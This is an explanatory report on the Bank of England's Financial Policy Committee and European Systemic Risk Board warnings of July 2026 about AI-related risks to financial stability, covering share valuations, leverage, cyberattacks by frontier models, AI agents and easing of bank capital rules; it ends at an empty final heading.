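# The Bank of England and European Systemic Risk Board warnings on AI and financial stability, July 2026

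## What was published on 7 July 2026, and by whom

On 7 July 2026 the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) each published a warning that artificial intelligence is a growing risk to the financial system. The ESRB is the European Union body that monitors risks to the EU's financial system and issues warnings and recommendations about them. Both feared that the most capable AI models would help criminals and hostile states break into banks, payment systems and the technology companies that serve them. The Bank also warned about the high share prices of AI companies, the borrowing behind some purchases of those shares, and the debt that pays for AI data centres. The ESRB's warning is about cyber risk and does not cover share prices or AI debt.

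Both bodies' basic concern is systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system disrupts the whole and harms the wider economy. If one bakery's oven breaks, customers can go to another bakery, but if every bakery in town buys flour from the same mill and the mill burns down, the town has no bread. In finance, the mill might be a payment system or a cloud-computing company that half the banks rent their computers from. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole system safe, as distinct from each firm.

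Leverage is the use of borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else) to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy. Most people use it when they take out a mortgage. A buyer who puts £20,000 of savings and a £180,000 loan into a £200,000 flat loses half of those savings, on paper, if the flat's price falls by 5%, and all of them if it falls by 10%. The homeowner can usually keep the flat through the fall, but a hedge fund often cannot keep its assets, because its lenders can ask for more cash as prices drop. The fund then has to sell assets to reduce its borrowing, which is called deleveraging, and these sales push prices down further.

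Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep its important services running through disruption and to restore them if they fail. A shop whose card reader breaks can keep selling if it takes cash and has a spare reader. A bank needs similar backups for salaries, card payments and cash machines, including for when its own systems and its supplier's are down at the same time.

### The Financial Policy Committee and its report

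The Bank's warning comes from its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies and acts on risks to the UK financial system. The committee was set up on 1 April 2013 to help strengthen British financial regulation, according to Mondo Visione's *UK Financial Stability Report Meetings* (2026). It normally has thirteen members. In summer 2026 they were Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor; five other senior Bank officials; Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms and markets behave; five people from outside the Bank; and a non-voting Treasury official.

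The FPC can give orders as well as recommendations. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page says the committee can set requirements for banks' capital, which absorbs unexpected losses. The committee can also make "comply or explain" recommendations to the FCA and to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. A regulator that decides not to comply must give its reasons in public.

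The committee used neither power on AI, relying instead on persuasion and monitoring. It told market participants to understand the size and concentration of their exposures, and it endorsed earlier official advice on preparing for AI-driven cyberattacks. An annex to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, lists the two recommendations outstanding after the committee's June meeting, one about the remit of the pensions regulator and the other about large mortgages. The committee also left the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks can draw on in bad times, at its neutral rate of 2%.

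Section 9W of the Bank of England Act 1998, *Financial stability reports by Financial Policy Committee* (1998), requires the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) to publish two such reports each calendar year. The Bank presents them to Parliament, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee then questions the Governor and other FPC members, as its *Bank of England Financial Stability Reports* page describes. A report would have come out that summer whatever had happened in AI, so any alarm has to be judged by how much of the report the FPC gave to AI and what it wrote there. Two of the six chapters are about AI, one on markets and finance and one on cyber risk. The other four cover the global outlook, hedge funds and private markets, household and company debt, and the banks, though AI also comes up in some of those.

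### The ESRB and its warning

ESRB warnings, by contrast, follow no timetable. The EU created the board after the 2008 financial crisis, on the advice of a group led by Jacques de Larosière, to oversee risk across the whole financial system. Under its founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the ESRB issues warnings when it judges a systemic risk to be significant, and recommendations when it wants particular remedies.

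Decisions belong to the General Board. According to the ESRB's *General Board* page, the voting members are:

- the President and Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB)
- the governors of the EU's national central banks, or in some cases representatives of other national authorities
- a representative of the European Commission
- the heads of the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets
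- the chairs of the board's two advisory committees, and the two vice-chairs of its scientific one

ECB President Christine Lagarde chairs the European Systemic Risk Board. National supervisors and the central bank governors of Norway and Iceland attend its meetings without a vote. The UK has no seat because it left the EU.

The ESRB "has no binding powers over its member institutions", according to Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*. Its recommendations do carry an obligation to "act or explain", under which recipients must report what they have done or justify doing nothing. The document of 7 July is a non-binding warning. The ESRB's founding regulation gives it the task of monitoring what follows from a warning, but does not oblige recipients to act or explain.

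It is also, in its own wording, a warning "of a general nature". The regulation allows warnings to be general or specific, and to go to the Union as a whole, to individual countries or to particular supervisors. General warnings are rare. EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning* describes one from September 2022, prompted by energy inflation, higher borrowing costs and the war in Ukraine, as the board's first. The 2026 warning has quite a narrow subject, and is general only in that it singles out no country or institution.

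Under the 2010 regulation, a simple majority of the General Board can adopt a warning, but publishing it takes two-thirds of the votes cast. The board must also tell the Council, where the EU's national governments meet, far enough in advance for it to react. Because the board cannot enforce its warnings, the vote to publish matters most. It means that a large majority of Europe's most senior central bankers and regulators were willing to make this warning public.

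In March 2026 the ESRB's General Board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated". By June it had raised the rating to "severe", according to the ESRB press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The ESRB's General Board adopted its warning on 25 June, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) met and completed its report on 26 June. Both bodies published on 7 July. The ESRB's warning appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 16 July as *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026).

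Two other European documents came out on 7 July. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a 22-page background note, sets out the analysis behind the warning, using data up to 1 June. The ECB, in its role as banking supervisor, sent a letter to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks, giving the banks until 31 October to produce a plan against AI-driven cyber threats. The ESRB has no powers of its own, but several of its members do, and it issues warnings partly to get them to act together.

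### What each document covers

| Subject | Bank of England | ESRB |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices of AI companies | Yes | No |
| Leverage in share markets | Yes | No |
| Debt that pays for AI data centres | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks using frontier AI models | Yes | Yes, the main subject |
| Reliance on shared technology suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| The EU's dependence on foreign AI companies | No | Yes |
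| AI agents in payments and trading | Briefly | No |
| Jobs and the wider economy | Left to later work | No |

The ESRB's document concerns AI's effects on cybersecurity. It does not cover AI's effects on share prices or company borrowing, so it does not support claims about an AI bubble. The Bank's report uses "frontier AI model" in its ordinary sense, to mean one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, but the ESRB uses the term only for those that can also materially affect cyberattack or cyberdefence. The ESRB's background note leaves aside the wider question of Europe's digital autonomy, although the ESRB does argue that the EU is exposed because most leading AI developers are in the United States and China.

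The chapter on AI and markets in the Bank's report excludes AI's wider effects on the economy, including those that come through the labour market, though the Bank promises further work on them. The chapter therefore does not assess the threat to financial stability if AI-driven job losses left many people unable to pay their mortgages. The report also focuses on risks to the UK. UK share indices contain far fewer AI companies than American ones, so the FPC worries about a fall in American share prices mainly because of its effect on British borrowers and markets.

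The two documents overlap on cyber risk, but their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because both bodies relied on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute for their account of what the new models could do. Their shared worry shows how experienced regulators judged much the same evidence, but it does not amount to two independent measurements.

### The setting in the summer of 2026

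Share prices had risen sharply, and AI accounted for much of the rise. The Bank of England reported that by late June the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks companies that design and make chips, had risen 97% since the start of the year. AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. The companies the Bank calls hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) build most AI data centres and were borrowing heavily to build more.

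This happened during an energy shock. War in the Middle East broke out in late February and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf. Oil stayed around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade. Inflation worries pushed up interest rates around the world. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, and energy prices fell to just above their pre-war levels. Share prices dropped when the fighting began but recovered quickly, and by late June both the S&P 500 and London's FTSE 100 were about 10% higher than in December.

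In spring 2026 two American AI companies announced models that were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's was Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's was GPT-5.5, which also had a specialised cyber version. Neither company gave the public unrestricted access to its latest cyber model. Instead, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave controlled access to selected technology firms, banks and governments, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers got similar tools.

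British officials reacted within weeks. Bailey said in April that he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos. The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA issued a joint statement on 15 May, as Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported. They said current models' cyber skills were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. The FPC endorsed the statement's advice in its July report.

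### The warnings of 2025

Both bodies had considered the subject before. In April 2025 the FPC published a paper on AI in the financial system, in its *Financial Stability in Focus* series, and it was still using the paper's framework a year later. The paper set out four ways in which AI might cause problems. Three concerned the financial industry's own use of AI: banks and insurers might rely on it for core decisions, such as whom to lend to; traders might use it more in financial markets; and many firms might come to depend on the same AI suppliers. The fourth was that AI might change the cyber threat from outside.

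The committee's December 2025 report looked at AI companies as investments. It discussed their share valuations and identified 2025 as a turning point, when the investment they needed outgrew the cash their businesses produced and so they began raising outside finance. The Bank of England wrote in July 2026 that this trend had "accelerated substantially" in the first half of the year.

Also in December 2025, the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, a panel made up largely of outside experts, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. The report covered a much wider range of risks than the warning that followed seven months later, and cyberattacks and other malicious uses were only one topic among many. The panel argued that AI could worsen existing weaknesses in the financial system, for instance when many firms rely on similar models from a few suppliers, or when machines trade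 faster than people can follow. The ESRB had already published reports in 2020 and 2022 that treated cyber risk as a possible source of systemic crisis, well before anyone had a model like Mythos.

Cyber risk was one of several risks listed in these papers, but by July 2026 it had become the most prominent. The ESRB devoted an entire warning to it, and the FPC called it the most immediate concern from rapidly advancing frontier AI. The FPC had reviewed its four channels in early 2026 and judged that the risks were likely to grow. It had also noted earlier that sudden, unforeseen shifts were plausible given the pace of the technology, and it regarded the advances of the following months as consistent with that.

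## The Bank of England's case: a resilient system facing several risks at once

The FPC said British banks, households and companies had come through a difficult year well. But several weaknesses in financial markets had grown, and it judged them more likely than in December 2025 to cause trouble at the same time.

The war in the Middle East tested the financial system's resilience. The Bank of England found that banks kept lending through the energy shock and showed no sign of refusing loans to protect their capital. Household and company debt was low by historical standards. In the market for gilts (UK government bonds), hedge funds sold to cut their borrowing, which made prices swing more, but trading continued. The test was incomplete because share prices recovered quickly, so investors who had bought shares with borrowed money did not face a long fall.

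The committee listed five weaknesses: high share prices, more borrowing to buy shares, heavy government debt, the new cyber threat, and strain in private credit (loans to companies from investment funds, outside banks and public bond markets). The Bank thought a fall in share prices alone was "unlikely to present a direct risk to UK financial stability". Its staff had modelled a large fall in AI shares and concluded that British banks could withstand it, although government bond markets kept working well in that exercise.

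Several of these risks could happen at the same time. Suppose investors decide that AI will earn much less than they had hoped. AI shares fall, and hedge funds forced to reduce their borrowing sell other assets too, including government bonds. Investors also lower their forecasts for economic growth, which makes government debts look harder to sustain, so they demand higher interest. Companies and homebuyers then pay more to borrow, just as governments have less money to help them. Cyber risk is less closely linked to the others. International tension makes cyberattacks more likely, and one could come while markets were already in trouble, although a fall in share prices would not cause it.

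The FPC put no figure on the increased chance of several problems occurring at once. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) already contained a similar warning, based on the economic damage from the war. By late June the agreement between the United States and Iran had reduced that danger, but the committee kept its judgement, citing the remaining uncertainty and the extra borrowing in share markets. Its caution soon looked justified, as fighting had resumed by 14 July, which Bailey acknowledged to MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). On 26 November the FPC warned again that energy, government debt and AI financing risks could hit together, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

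### How the FPC plans to monitor AI

The July report introduced a framework for tracking AI's effects on markets and lending, separate from the 2025 framework, which is mainly about how financial firms use AI. The new framework has two channels. The first is the financing of data centres and other infrastructure, where the risk is that AI companies cannot raise enough money or cannot repay what they borrow. The second is how quickly businesses and households adopt AI, which determines whether the expected profits arrive.

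Four factors drive the two channels:

- **Capacity:** whether AI companies can build enough data centres, which need chips, electricity and water.
- **Finance:** whether investors are able and willing to keep paying for them, and how AI changes the flow of money to everyone else.
- **Capability:** whether AI can carry out tasks reliably, quickly and on a large scale.
- **Adoption:** when and how businesses and individuals choose to use it.

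Trouble with one can spread to the rest. If a finished data centre waits two years for a grid connection, its owner earns nothing from it but still owes interest. The shortage of computing power keeps AI expensive, so fewer businesses adopt it, and lenders grow warier of financing the next data centre. AI can therefore disappoint investors even if the technology works. The Bank noted that businesses may take time to trust a capable system, which may delay the revenue a company needs to repay its loans on time.

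AI adoption also matters for governments. A government can carry its debt more easily if its economy grows faster, and investors already expect AI to raise growth. If investors stopped expecting this, borrowing costs could rise, particularly for countries with large debts. The Bank also said that very heavy investment in AI competes for the world's savings and can push up interest rates even while the boom lasts.

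The FPC will track these developments using surveys of AI adoption, financial and labour market data, and news about the technology. The framework contains no thresholds, such as a level of AI debt at which the committee would act, so outsiders can't easily use it to hold the FPC to account.

The committee also wants AI investment to succeed. It has a secondary duty to support economic growth, and the UK has more data centres planned than any other country in Europe. The FPC is looking for obstacles to long-term investment that it could help to remove. Bailey said at the press conference that he was "very positive on AI" (Bank of England, 2026).

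### New weaknesses, triggers and shocks from abroad

The Bank distinguished three ways AI could do harm. It could create a weakness, as it has by concentrating much of the value of world share markets in a few related companies. It could trigger an existing weakness. Hedge funds used borrowed money long before the AI boom, for example, but bad news about AI could force them to sell. And it could bring in a shock from abroad, such as a fall in American share prices.

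A single crash could do all three, but the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Limits on hedge fund borrowing would help whether the bad news was about AI, oil or something else. The FPC cannot prevent a shock from abroad, so its main defence is strong banks and markets at home. This helps explain why its policy work concerns banks, hedge funds and bond markets, not AI companies' own decisions.

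AI is also changing which investments rise and fall together. In early 2026 new AI models led investors to doubt the future of some software companies, and the Bank saw this as a sign that progress in AI could bring losses elsewhere. Loans to seemingly unrelated businesses can also become linked. For example, a bank that lends to a chipmaker and an electricity company may think it has spread its risks, but if both now depend on data centre construction, both loans could go bad together. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee asks firms to update their assumptions about such connections. That may be difficult, because much AI borrowing is opaque and a lender may not know how much of its money depends on AI.

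### AI agents in trading and payments

At the press conference, a journalist suggested that AI posed a "double whammy" of high share prices and cyberattacks. Bailey called it a "triple whammy", adding financial firms' own use of AI as the third risk. The FPC considers this third risk less immediate and in some respects speculative. The committee is most interested in AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of actions with little human oversight.

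Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for financial stability, explained why such distant risks deserve attention now. Her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), given at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, at the end of June, began with the speed of AI progress. The length of software task that the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. "We were surprised this Spring," she said of the new models' cyber skills, and told central banks to expect more surprises. If she is right, regulators who wait until a new use of AI is common may have little time to write rules for it.

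In trading, firms still use agents mostly for research, writing code and similar low-risk work. Breeden feared that agents might later run trading strategies and respond similarly to the same event. If thousands of them sold at once, prices would fall further and faster. People already sell together when they panic, so regulators need to know whether agents would sell together more than people do.

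The Bank is working on Project Logos with Germany's central bank and the London innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The researchers have agents built on large language models manage investment portfolios in a simulated market, and study which design features make them herd. Neither Breeden nor the FPC reported any results. A simulation can compare agent designs, but it will be a weaker guide to real markets, where people supervise the agents and can switch them off.

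Breeden suggested that developers might build public goals, such as orderly markets, into an agent's objectives. She also suggested that exchanges might need something like today's circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, or a kill switch for faulty AI models.

Shoppers mostly use agents for recommendations and still make the payment themselves. Technology companies and payment firms want to automate this last step, so that a customer could tell an agent to "refill my fridge". The customer would need a safe way to approve many purchases in advance, and someone would have to cover the loss when the agent bought the wrong thing or paid a fraudster. These consumer protection issues could affect the whole system if agents moved large sums very quickly and many payments failed or had to be reversed. The Bank also cited the International Monetary Fund's concern that an AI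 model may respond differently to the same request at different times, while a payment system has to produce a definite and legally final result every time.

Current rules are mostly technology-neutral, meaning a bank has the same duties whatever tools it uses. Breeden doubted that this would always be enough. The rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and she thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

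Breeden's most pressing concern was still cyberattack, and she asked what should happen when defences fail. Deposit insurance protects customers if a bank runs out of money, but no equivalent exists if its computers stop working. She asked whether one bank should be able to temporarily take over another's basic services, citing Ukraine's wartime "Power Banking" programme, or whether key firms should have to keep a completely separate backup. She did not commit the Bank to either option.

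### Easing the rules on banks

On the day of its warning, the FPC also proposed loosening part of the rules on bank capital. Capital is the money a bank has from its shareholders rather than from depositors and lenders. If shareholders provided £5 of the £100 a bank has lent, the bank can lose £5 before its depositors and lenders lose anything.

Regulators measure a bank's capital in two ways. One compares it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The other, the leverage ratio, compares it with nearly everything the bank has lent or invested, without adjusting for risk. Despite its name, a higher leverage ratio means less borrowing. The second measure is a backstop in case the first underestimates the risks.

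If a bank has £100 billion of safe mortgages and the rules count each pound at 20p, it has £20 billion of risk-weighted assets, and a 13% capital requirement comes to £2.6 billion. A 3.25% leverage requirement applies to the full £100 billion and comes to £3.25 billion, so this backstop determines how much capital the bank needs. The leverage ratio had become the binding rule for three of Britain's seven largest banks, according to FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements*.

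The countercyclical capital buffer is part of the risk-weighted rules. The FPC can raise it when risks build up and cut it in a downturn. The committee held it at 2% because British households and companies did not have too much debt, and because earlier stress tests suggested that banks could survive conditions much worse than expected. This decision can be reconciled with the warning because the FPC sets the buffer according to possible losses on banks' UK business, while much of the danger from AI lies in American shares and non-bank funds.

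The leverage proposals were harder to reconcile with it. They came from a side effect of the FPC's 2019 decision to raise the normal level of the countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2%. Regulators lowered other risk-weighted requirements to compensate but did not adjust the leverage rules, which contain an add-on equal to 35% of the buffer. For a bank lending only in the UK, the add-on therefore rose from about 0.35% to 0.7% of its exposures. The change most affected large domestic banks with many mortgages.

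The FPC proposed to:

- abolish the countercyclical add-on
- raise a separate add-on for banks whose failure would threaten the whole system, from 35% to 50% of their equivalent risk-weighted buffers
- cut the minimum leverage ratio from 3.25% to 3%, and add a 0.25% buffer that the committee could release in a crisis or increase if risks grew

Together with changes to the Bank's stress tests, this would lower the ratio that large banks must maintain by about 0.2 percentage points overall, or £200 million of capital for every £100 billion of exposures. The FPC also reaffirmed 13% as its benchmark for the banking system's risk-weighted capital. It had cut the benchmark from 14% seven months earlier, as the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) sets out.

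Ben Martin of *The Times* asked whether the Bank was planting the seeds of another financial crisis. Martin Arnold of the *Financial Times* asked why the Bank was cutting requirements in good times, when regulators are supposed to build up capital for bad ones. He also asked why it was lowering a backstop just as banks were hitting it.

Bailey agreed that hitting the backstop was no reason to lower it, and said the Bank was correcting an anomaly. He saw no case for demanding more capital from banks that had come through several shocks. If the problem was borrowing in financial markets, he preferred to address it through rules for those markets. Still, in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*, Bailey (2026) called the package "a finely balanced judgement".

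The committee's members all agreed on relief for the large domestic banks, but they were divided over the effects of the wider package. Some feared it would lead banks to lend more to hedge funds and other market investors, and thought that some firms would probably need offsetting measures. Most expected the effect to be small. Randall Kroszner, an external member of the FPC, told MPs that a change of 0.2 percentage points did not seem material to him.

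The objection is weak for relief to mortgage lenders, whose customers are not the source of the danger. It is stronger for relief to banks that finance hedge funds, because the market rules that Bailey preferred did not yet exist. The Bank was considering central clearing and minimum "haircuts" for gilt repo, a form of short-term borrowing secured on government bonds. A haircut is the lender's safety margin. With a 2% haircut, a fund can borrow £98 against a £100 bond. Such rules would limit borrowing against gilts but would not directly limit borrowing to buy AI shares, which had grown most notably since December.

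The FPC kept open the option of changing its plans by promising to check for gaps in the protection of UK markets before it consulted on the package. The consultation was due to finish in 2027, according to *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (Saker-Clark, 2026). Financial News reported that in November the committee kept the 13% benchmark and was still planning lower capital floors.

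### The Treasury Committee hearing

A week after the report came out, MPs on the Treasury Committee questioned Bailey, Nathanaël Benjamin (the Bank's executive director for financial stability), and Kroszner and Stephen Blyth, both external members of the FPC. One of the MPs, John Glen, passed on banks' complaints that capital requirements were still too high, including a claim that British banks had to hold 1.9 percentage points more capital than American rivals. Kroszner answered that different accounting rules made such comparisons "more of an art than a science". Another MP, Chris Coghlan, pointed out that banks had also asked for lighter rules before the 2008 financial crisis. Bailey said memories of that crisis were fading, and that banks' resilience was no reason to relax the standards that had produced it.

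Glen also asked whether the easing would benefit the economy or the banks' shareholders. Bailey said banks were earning good profits and could choose to keep the money and lend more, so their capital was not a fixed amount. He had already told reporters that he would not cap payments to shareholders, so nothing guarantees that the easing will lead to more lending.

Bobby Dean asked what the Bank had failed to foresee about AI. Bailey replied that the developers had been surprised too, and that he had discussed this with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He attributed the sudden progress to models that were "self-learning" in a recursive process. This went further than the FPC's record of its June meeting, in which the committee noted early signs of AI helping to develop new AI but called fully autonomous self-improvement unproven.

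Dean also asked whether Bailey still thought technology-neutral rules were adequate. Bailey gave no direct answer, but he raised doubts about who would be responsible for an AI agent. He reasoned that a human agent who exceeds his instructions can be liable, but nobody can sue software, so a bank might have to answer for everything its AI agents did. Bailey stressed that he was not a lawyer and that the question was largely untested. John Grady, an MP and former lawyer, asked him to reply in writing.

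Blyth said current share prices depended on "a very optimistic future earnings path", though he was not sure they amounted to an AI bubble. He could not say whether a crash had become more likely in the past year, but he thought it would now do more damage because investors and AI companies had borrowed so much. Bailey said the effects of a crash would "wash over" the UK.

Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, asked whether a sudden fall in share prices could stop the gilt market from working. Bailey did not estimate the risk, but said the market had held up that year and that the Bank had many more tools for such an emergency than it used to. Yuan Yang asked when the promised gilt repo reforms would arrive. Benjamin said the Bank would give an update in its next report. When Yang asked whether that meant new measures, he said it would be only an update on the Bank's thinking.

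## The European Systemic Risk Board's case: a lasting rise in cyber risk

The ESRB raised its rating for systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared between the two ratings. The June rating is a judgement by the General Board, which attached no probability to it. In November, Lagarde, the board's chair, called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

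The ESRB argues that a shortage of experts helped protect systems from attack. Until recently, skilled people needed a long time to find a serious vulnerability (a weakness in software) and to write an exploit (a method of using the weakness to break in). The ESRB believes that frontier AI models have removed much of this protection, and that more such models will follow. Developers trained the 2026 models to write good code, and the models' skill at breaking into systems was a by-product. Models trained specifically to find weaknesses could be even better at it.

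It is less clear how long the danger will last. The ESRB describes "a structural increase in systemic cyber risk" in its background note, but in the formal warning it says only that a permanent increase could result if attacks succeeded against many institutions at once. It expects AI to strengthen defences gradually over the next few years, and predicts in the note that defence will probably outweigh attack in the long run. If so, the increase in risk will not be permanent, unless attacks become frequent enough to offset the better defences. The ESRB's case for several years of higher risk is therefore stronger than its case for a permanent increase.

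The board also says that no "fully effective mitigation framework" yet exists, though it is hard to think of any financial risk that has one. The EU does have relevant laws. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets technology-risk rules for financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act will make manufacturers of digital products deal with vulnerabilities, though it does not apply in full until December 2027. Financial authorities also have a scheme for coordinating their response to a major cross-border cyber incident, which the ESRB recommended in 2021. But the ESRB argues that firms cannot protect themselves by acting alone, because they share so much software and so many suppliers. It wants AI developers, software companies, security firms, banks, public authorities and the people who maintain free, publicly shared software to work together.

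### Three asymmetries

The ESRB thinks frontier AI models will widen the gaps between jurisdictions, between attackers and defenders, and between well-resourced and poorly resourced institutions. It calls these gaps asymmetries.

Most of the companies able to build these models are American, and a few, such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, are Chinese. The ESRB names France's Mistral as the only prominent one in the EU. An EU bank that wants to check its systems with the best model therefore depends on a foreign company and that company's government. The ESRB fears that a foreign government could put pressure on the EU by withholding access, or use the models directly against the EU's financial system. It also worries that if investors came to see European banks as poorly defended, they might charge more to lend to them or take their business elsewhere.

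The EU has some influence over foreign developers, because its AI Act applies to general-purpose models they offer in Europe. The ESRB sees the Act as one way to address some of its concerns. But the Act does little to help European banks get models that developers will not sell in Europe.

Defenders lag behind attackers because of the other work that a repair requires. An attacker can have a model scan popular software, combine several minor vulnerabilities into a serious one, write an exploit, adapt it to a particular bank and move through the bank's network. The ESRB says this lowers the "price of admission", so banks now have to worry about groups they could once ignore. In *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, Yong (2026) likewise argues that the models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack.

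A bank can use the same model as an attacker to find the same vulnerability, but it still has to fix it. Unlike the attacker, the bank must keep its services running, test the repair and follow its regulators' rules on changing important systems. It may also have to wait for a slower supplier, or work on an old system whose designers gave little thought to security.

Smaller institutions will find all this harder because the costs of licences for defensive tools, specialist staff and dealing with regulators do not shrink in proportion to a bank's size. If the minimum were €5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the profit of a bank that earns €20 million, but only 0.1% of the profit of one that earns €5 billion. The ESRB argues that the weakest link could affect the stability of the whole system, but this depends on how that institution is connected to others. A small savings bank could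 probably go offline for a day without much harm to other banks, unless attackers used it to reach a payment system or its troubles frightened other banks' customers. The ESRB suggests that financial firms could extend their existing joint security schemes to include frontier AI models, which would spread some of the cost.

### Four pressure points

The ESRB expects the strain on operational resilience to appear in four areas: time, the capability of defenders, concentration, and the capability of authorities.

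The ESRB says that a frontier AI model can now write an exploit in minutes or hours, a task that took human experts days or weeks. This can leave banks less time to install a patch, the change that repairs a vulnerability. Banks normally test patches before installing them, since a faulty patch can take down the service it was supposed to protect. If too many urgent patches arrive together, a bank has to choose between installing them with less testing and leaving known vulnerabilities open.

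Defenders' capability includes how well a bank can test its own systems with AI and how well it can detect and respond to an intruder. Having staff investigate an alarm first gives the intruder more time inside, but letting software shut systems down automatically may cut customers off over a false alarm. The ESRB adds that a bank may struggle to know where it is using AI, because AI appears in customer services, internal agents, everyday business processes and suppliers' products.

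Concentration means that many banks rely on a few AI companies, which rely on cloud companies and widely used software, so one flaw could expose many banks at once.

The authorities also have to keep up with attackers, because they write the tests that banks must pass and decide how quickly a bank should be able to recover. A supervisor who bases those tests on last year's attackers might approve a bank that current attackers could break into. The ESRB asks supervisors to take the new models into account and promises to reassess the threat in each quarterly review.

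Most of these problems could trouble a single bank without harming anyone else, so the ESRB also has to explain how they would threaten the whole system.

### From many attacks to a crisis

The ESRB calls the risk systematic when attackers hit many institutions independently, and systemic when the attacks together impair the financial system. (Investors instead use "systematic risk" to mean risk that they cannot avoid by spreading their investments.) For example, if burglars break into a dozen bakeries in a month, the risk to bakeries is systematic, and it becomes systemic if the break-ins leave the town short of bread.

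Most cyber incidents in finance have so far stayed local. The ESRB argues that stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and rarely overlapping, and that AI could change both. Overlaps can increase much faster than attacks do. If 100 banks each suffer a serious outage on one day in a thousand, independently of one another, two or more will be down together on about two days a year. If outages become ten times as common, that rises to about 96 days a year, even without coordinated attacks.

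Two small banks going offline together is far from a crisis, but the ESRB says such disruptions could lead to one, mainly through loss of confidence. After repeated disruptions, customers might conclude that the whole system is fragile and move their money, even out of banks that have not been attacked. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so they cannot repay everyone at once. The ESRB calls such reactions "irrational", though taking savings out of a bank that keeps going offline seems sensible for any one customer, and the harm comes when very many do it.

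Cyber risk could also weaken banks gradually. If they have to spend more on security every year, lower profits leave them less able to withstand other shocks.

Some targets are so important that one successful attack could be systemic. They include payment systems and the clearing and settlement systems that complete trades by exchanging money for securities. Banks have few alternatives if one of these stops. In 2020 the ESRB identified speed, scale and malign intention as the features that could help a cyber incident spread through the financial system, and it now says frontier AI models amplify them.

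The ESRB's argument about shared infrastructure is more convincing than its argument about confidence. It cites no case in which cyberattacks caused a run on banks, and does not estimate how many disruptions customers would tolerate before moving their money.

### Three hypothetical attacks

In an appendix to its note, the ESRB describes three ways events might unfold.

In the mildest scenario, organised criminals and state-linked hackers attack smaller banks, crypto companies and other firms outside banking for money. They steal assets, order large transfers and use ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. No institution in the EU has authorised access to a frontier AI model, and nobody is sure whether the models for sale on the dark web are genuine. Most banks suffer only minor losses, but one fails and the authorities have to step in, and some crypto companies go bankrupt.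 Worried customers move from small banks to large ones, and some money leaves the EU. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller firms, which drives away more money, but the wider system keeps working.

A quieter scenario involves foreign intelligence services that want secrets. Within three months they have broken into the systems of most large banks and financial authorities. The banks notice oddities but mostly put them down to noise. The ECB and several national central banks see more attacks but remain convinced that none has succeeded. The EU tries to obtain frontier AI models for its financial authorities and fails. Foreign competitors use the stolen information to anticipate European banks' plans and win business from them. Again nothing stops working, but the EU loses secrets, trust and market share.

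In the worst scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier AI model. It looks for ways into the EU's payment, clearing and settlement systems, while Western intelligence expects it to attack military, energy and water targets. It also prepares a disinformation campaign to frighten the public. When the state fears that the model will leak, it attacks early with whatever access it has gained. It then leaks the model on purpose, so that criminals and activist hackers join in. Backup arrangements cannot cope, and the EU's financial sector suffers severe short-term and long-term damage.

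The ESRB attaches no likelihood to any of these scenarios, and says it wrote them to help discussion, not to predict events. Only the attack on payment and settlement systems ends in a systemic crisis, and that outcome requires an intelligence failure, undetected break-ins, a propaganda campaign and a deliberate leak. The ESRB assumed in all three scenarios that EU institutions lack authorised access to comparable models, so the scenarios cannot show that access would have prevented the harm.

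### Access to the strongest models

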